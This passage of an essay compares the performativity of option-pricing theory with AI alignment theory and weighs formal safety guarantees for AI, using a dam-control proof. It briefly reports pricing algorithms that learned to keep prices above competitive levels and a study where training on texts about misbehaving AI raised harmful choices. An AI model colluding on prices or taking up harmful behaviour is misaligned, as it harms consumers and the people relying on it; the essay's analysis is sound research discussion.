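A simplified case shows how the formula could affect prices. Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and will be worth either 110 or 90 tomorrow. An option to buy it tomorrow for 100 will then be worth 10 dollars or nothing. A trader can get the same result by borrowing 45 dollars, adding 5 of her own and buying half a share. Tomorrow the half share will be worth 55 or 45, which leaves her with 10 or nothing after she repays the loan (ignoring interest). The option should therefore cost 5 dollars. If people are paying 7, she can sell them options,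 buy half a share for each to cover what she will owe, and keep 2 dollars per option whatever the share does. As more traders do this, their selling pushes the price down towards 5.

Early option prices in Chicago fitted the formula poorly. Black sold traders sheets of prices calculated from it, and they traded on the differences between those prices and the market's. The formula also assumes that people can borrow and trade freely at no cost, and both became easier and cheaper over time. By the end of the decade, market prices fitted the formula closely. MacKenzie and Millo concluded that the formula succeeded because traders used it and the market changed to fit its assumptions, not because it had correctly described existing prices.

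The close fit ended with the crash of October 1987. If the share in the example falls to 80, the trader's half share is worth only 40 dollars, which isn't enough to repay her loan. Many large investors had been using portfolio insurance, a strategy that grew out of the same theory and required them to sell as prices fell. Their selling probably made the crash worse, so using a theory can also make it less accurate.

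Training on scores may already be making the rational agent a better description of AI, and trade could do the same. If an AI agent that books travel has circular preferences over tickets, someone will eventually use them to take its owner's money, and its developer will have a reason to remove the fault. The coherence argument needs dealers who exploit such preferences, and trade would supply them, but only for preferences about things that people buy and sell.

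AI agents might also make markets more like the Arrow–Debreu model, because they can compare prices with almost no effort. But Hadfield and Koh point out that if AI shoppers' mistakes are biased in the same direction, prices may stop reflecting what people want. The danger is greater if millions of people use the same model. Hadfield and Koh also report experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, so rational machines needn't take prices as given.

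Theories about AI can also affect models through the text the models learn from. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained fairly small language models on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose harmful options more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved systems reduced the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Researchers who publish predictions about dangerous AI may therefore make those predictions slightly more likely to come true.

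Performativity helps the defenders of a theory only where something corrects departures from the theory. In Chicago, traders could profit from any gap between an option's market price and the price the formula gave. Developers can correct a model only in the situations they include in training, and nobody knows how far the correction carries over to other situations.

### AI with proved guarantees

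Some researchers want to restore the control that the logicists had. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems mathematical guarantees with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

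Suppose a program controls a dam, and the water must never rise above 100 metres. According to the world model, rain adds at most 3 metres a day, and opening the gates removes 4. The program opens the gates for the day whenever the level is above 96 metres in the morning. We can prove that this is safe if the water starts below 100 metres:

- If the level is 96 metres or less, the gates stay shut, and the water reaches at most 96 + 3 = 99 metres.
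- If it is between 96 and 100 metres, the gates open, and the water ends the day at most at 100 + 3 − 4 = 99 metres.

The proof covers every day the dam stands, including days on which nobody has tested the program. But if the water is at 99 metres and a storm adds 6, it rises to 101. The proof is still valid, because the mistake is in the world model. Andrew Dickson's main criticism in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* was that proofs are about symbols, and we can't prove that the symbols describe the physical world.

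Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they state their guarantees relative to a world model. They can also reply that an explicit assumption is easier to correct than a hidden one. If engineers replace 3 metres with 6, no program can pass, because the water rises even with the gates open, so the engineers would learn that they need larger gates. This is a good reply for dams, where engineers have records of rainfall. An assistant that sends messages and edits files would need a world model of how people react to its actions, and writing that down is much like the task the logicists failed at.

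Existing results are far narrower than the proposal. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks, each with only 300 units, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. ARIA, a British research agency, has since put £59 million into a programme based on ideas like Dalrymple's. As of October 2026, no one has produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose language model acting in the world at large.

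### Timing, size and stakes

Timing partly excuses the alignment theorists. Economists could have visited shops and factories, but MIRI's researchers had no data about systems that did not yet exist. Without examples, though, they were also more likely to idealize away something important. The excuse is weaker now that researchers can study AI agents that carry out long tasks, even if future systems turn out to be different.

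Alignment theory's small size mostly counts in its favour, because its theorists had little power to crowd out other work. But general equilibrium theory attracted enough able mathematicians to expose its limits, and a small group that shares a few definitions may take longer to find the flaws in them.

The higher stakes in AI are a reason both for and against early theory. If the new match had gone badly, the board could have returned to the old algorithm the following year. People may not get a second chance with an AI system that can outwit them, which is a good reason to start on the theory before there is anything to test. But a mistaken theory would also do more harm, because a developer who trusts a faulty guarantee might release a system that she would otherwise have held back.

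Language models have made theorems easier to prove, which could make premature mathematization worse. Debreu and his colleagues had to work out every theorem themselves, so they could elaborate a framework only so far. A proof checker can't determine whether a definition of "goal" or "safe" is a good one, so a field with a poor definition could now accumulate correct theorems about it faster than the economists did. Researchers could use the same tools to look for absurd consequences of their definitions, as Hanks and McDermott did by hand with four axioms about a gun. That would expose poor definitions sooner, but someone would still have to recognize that a consequence is absurd.
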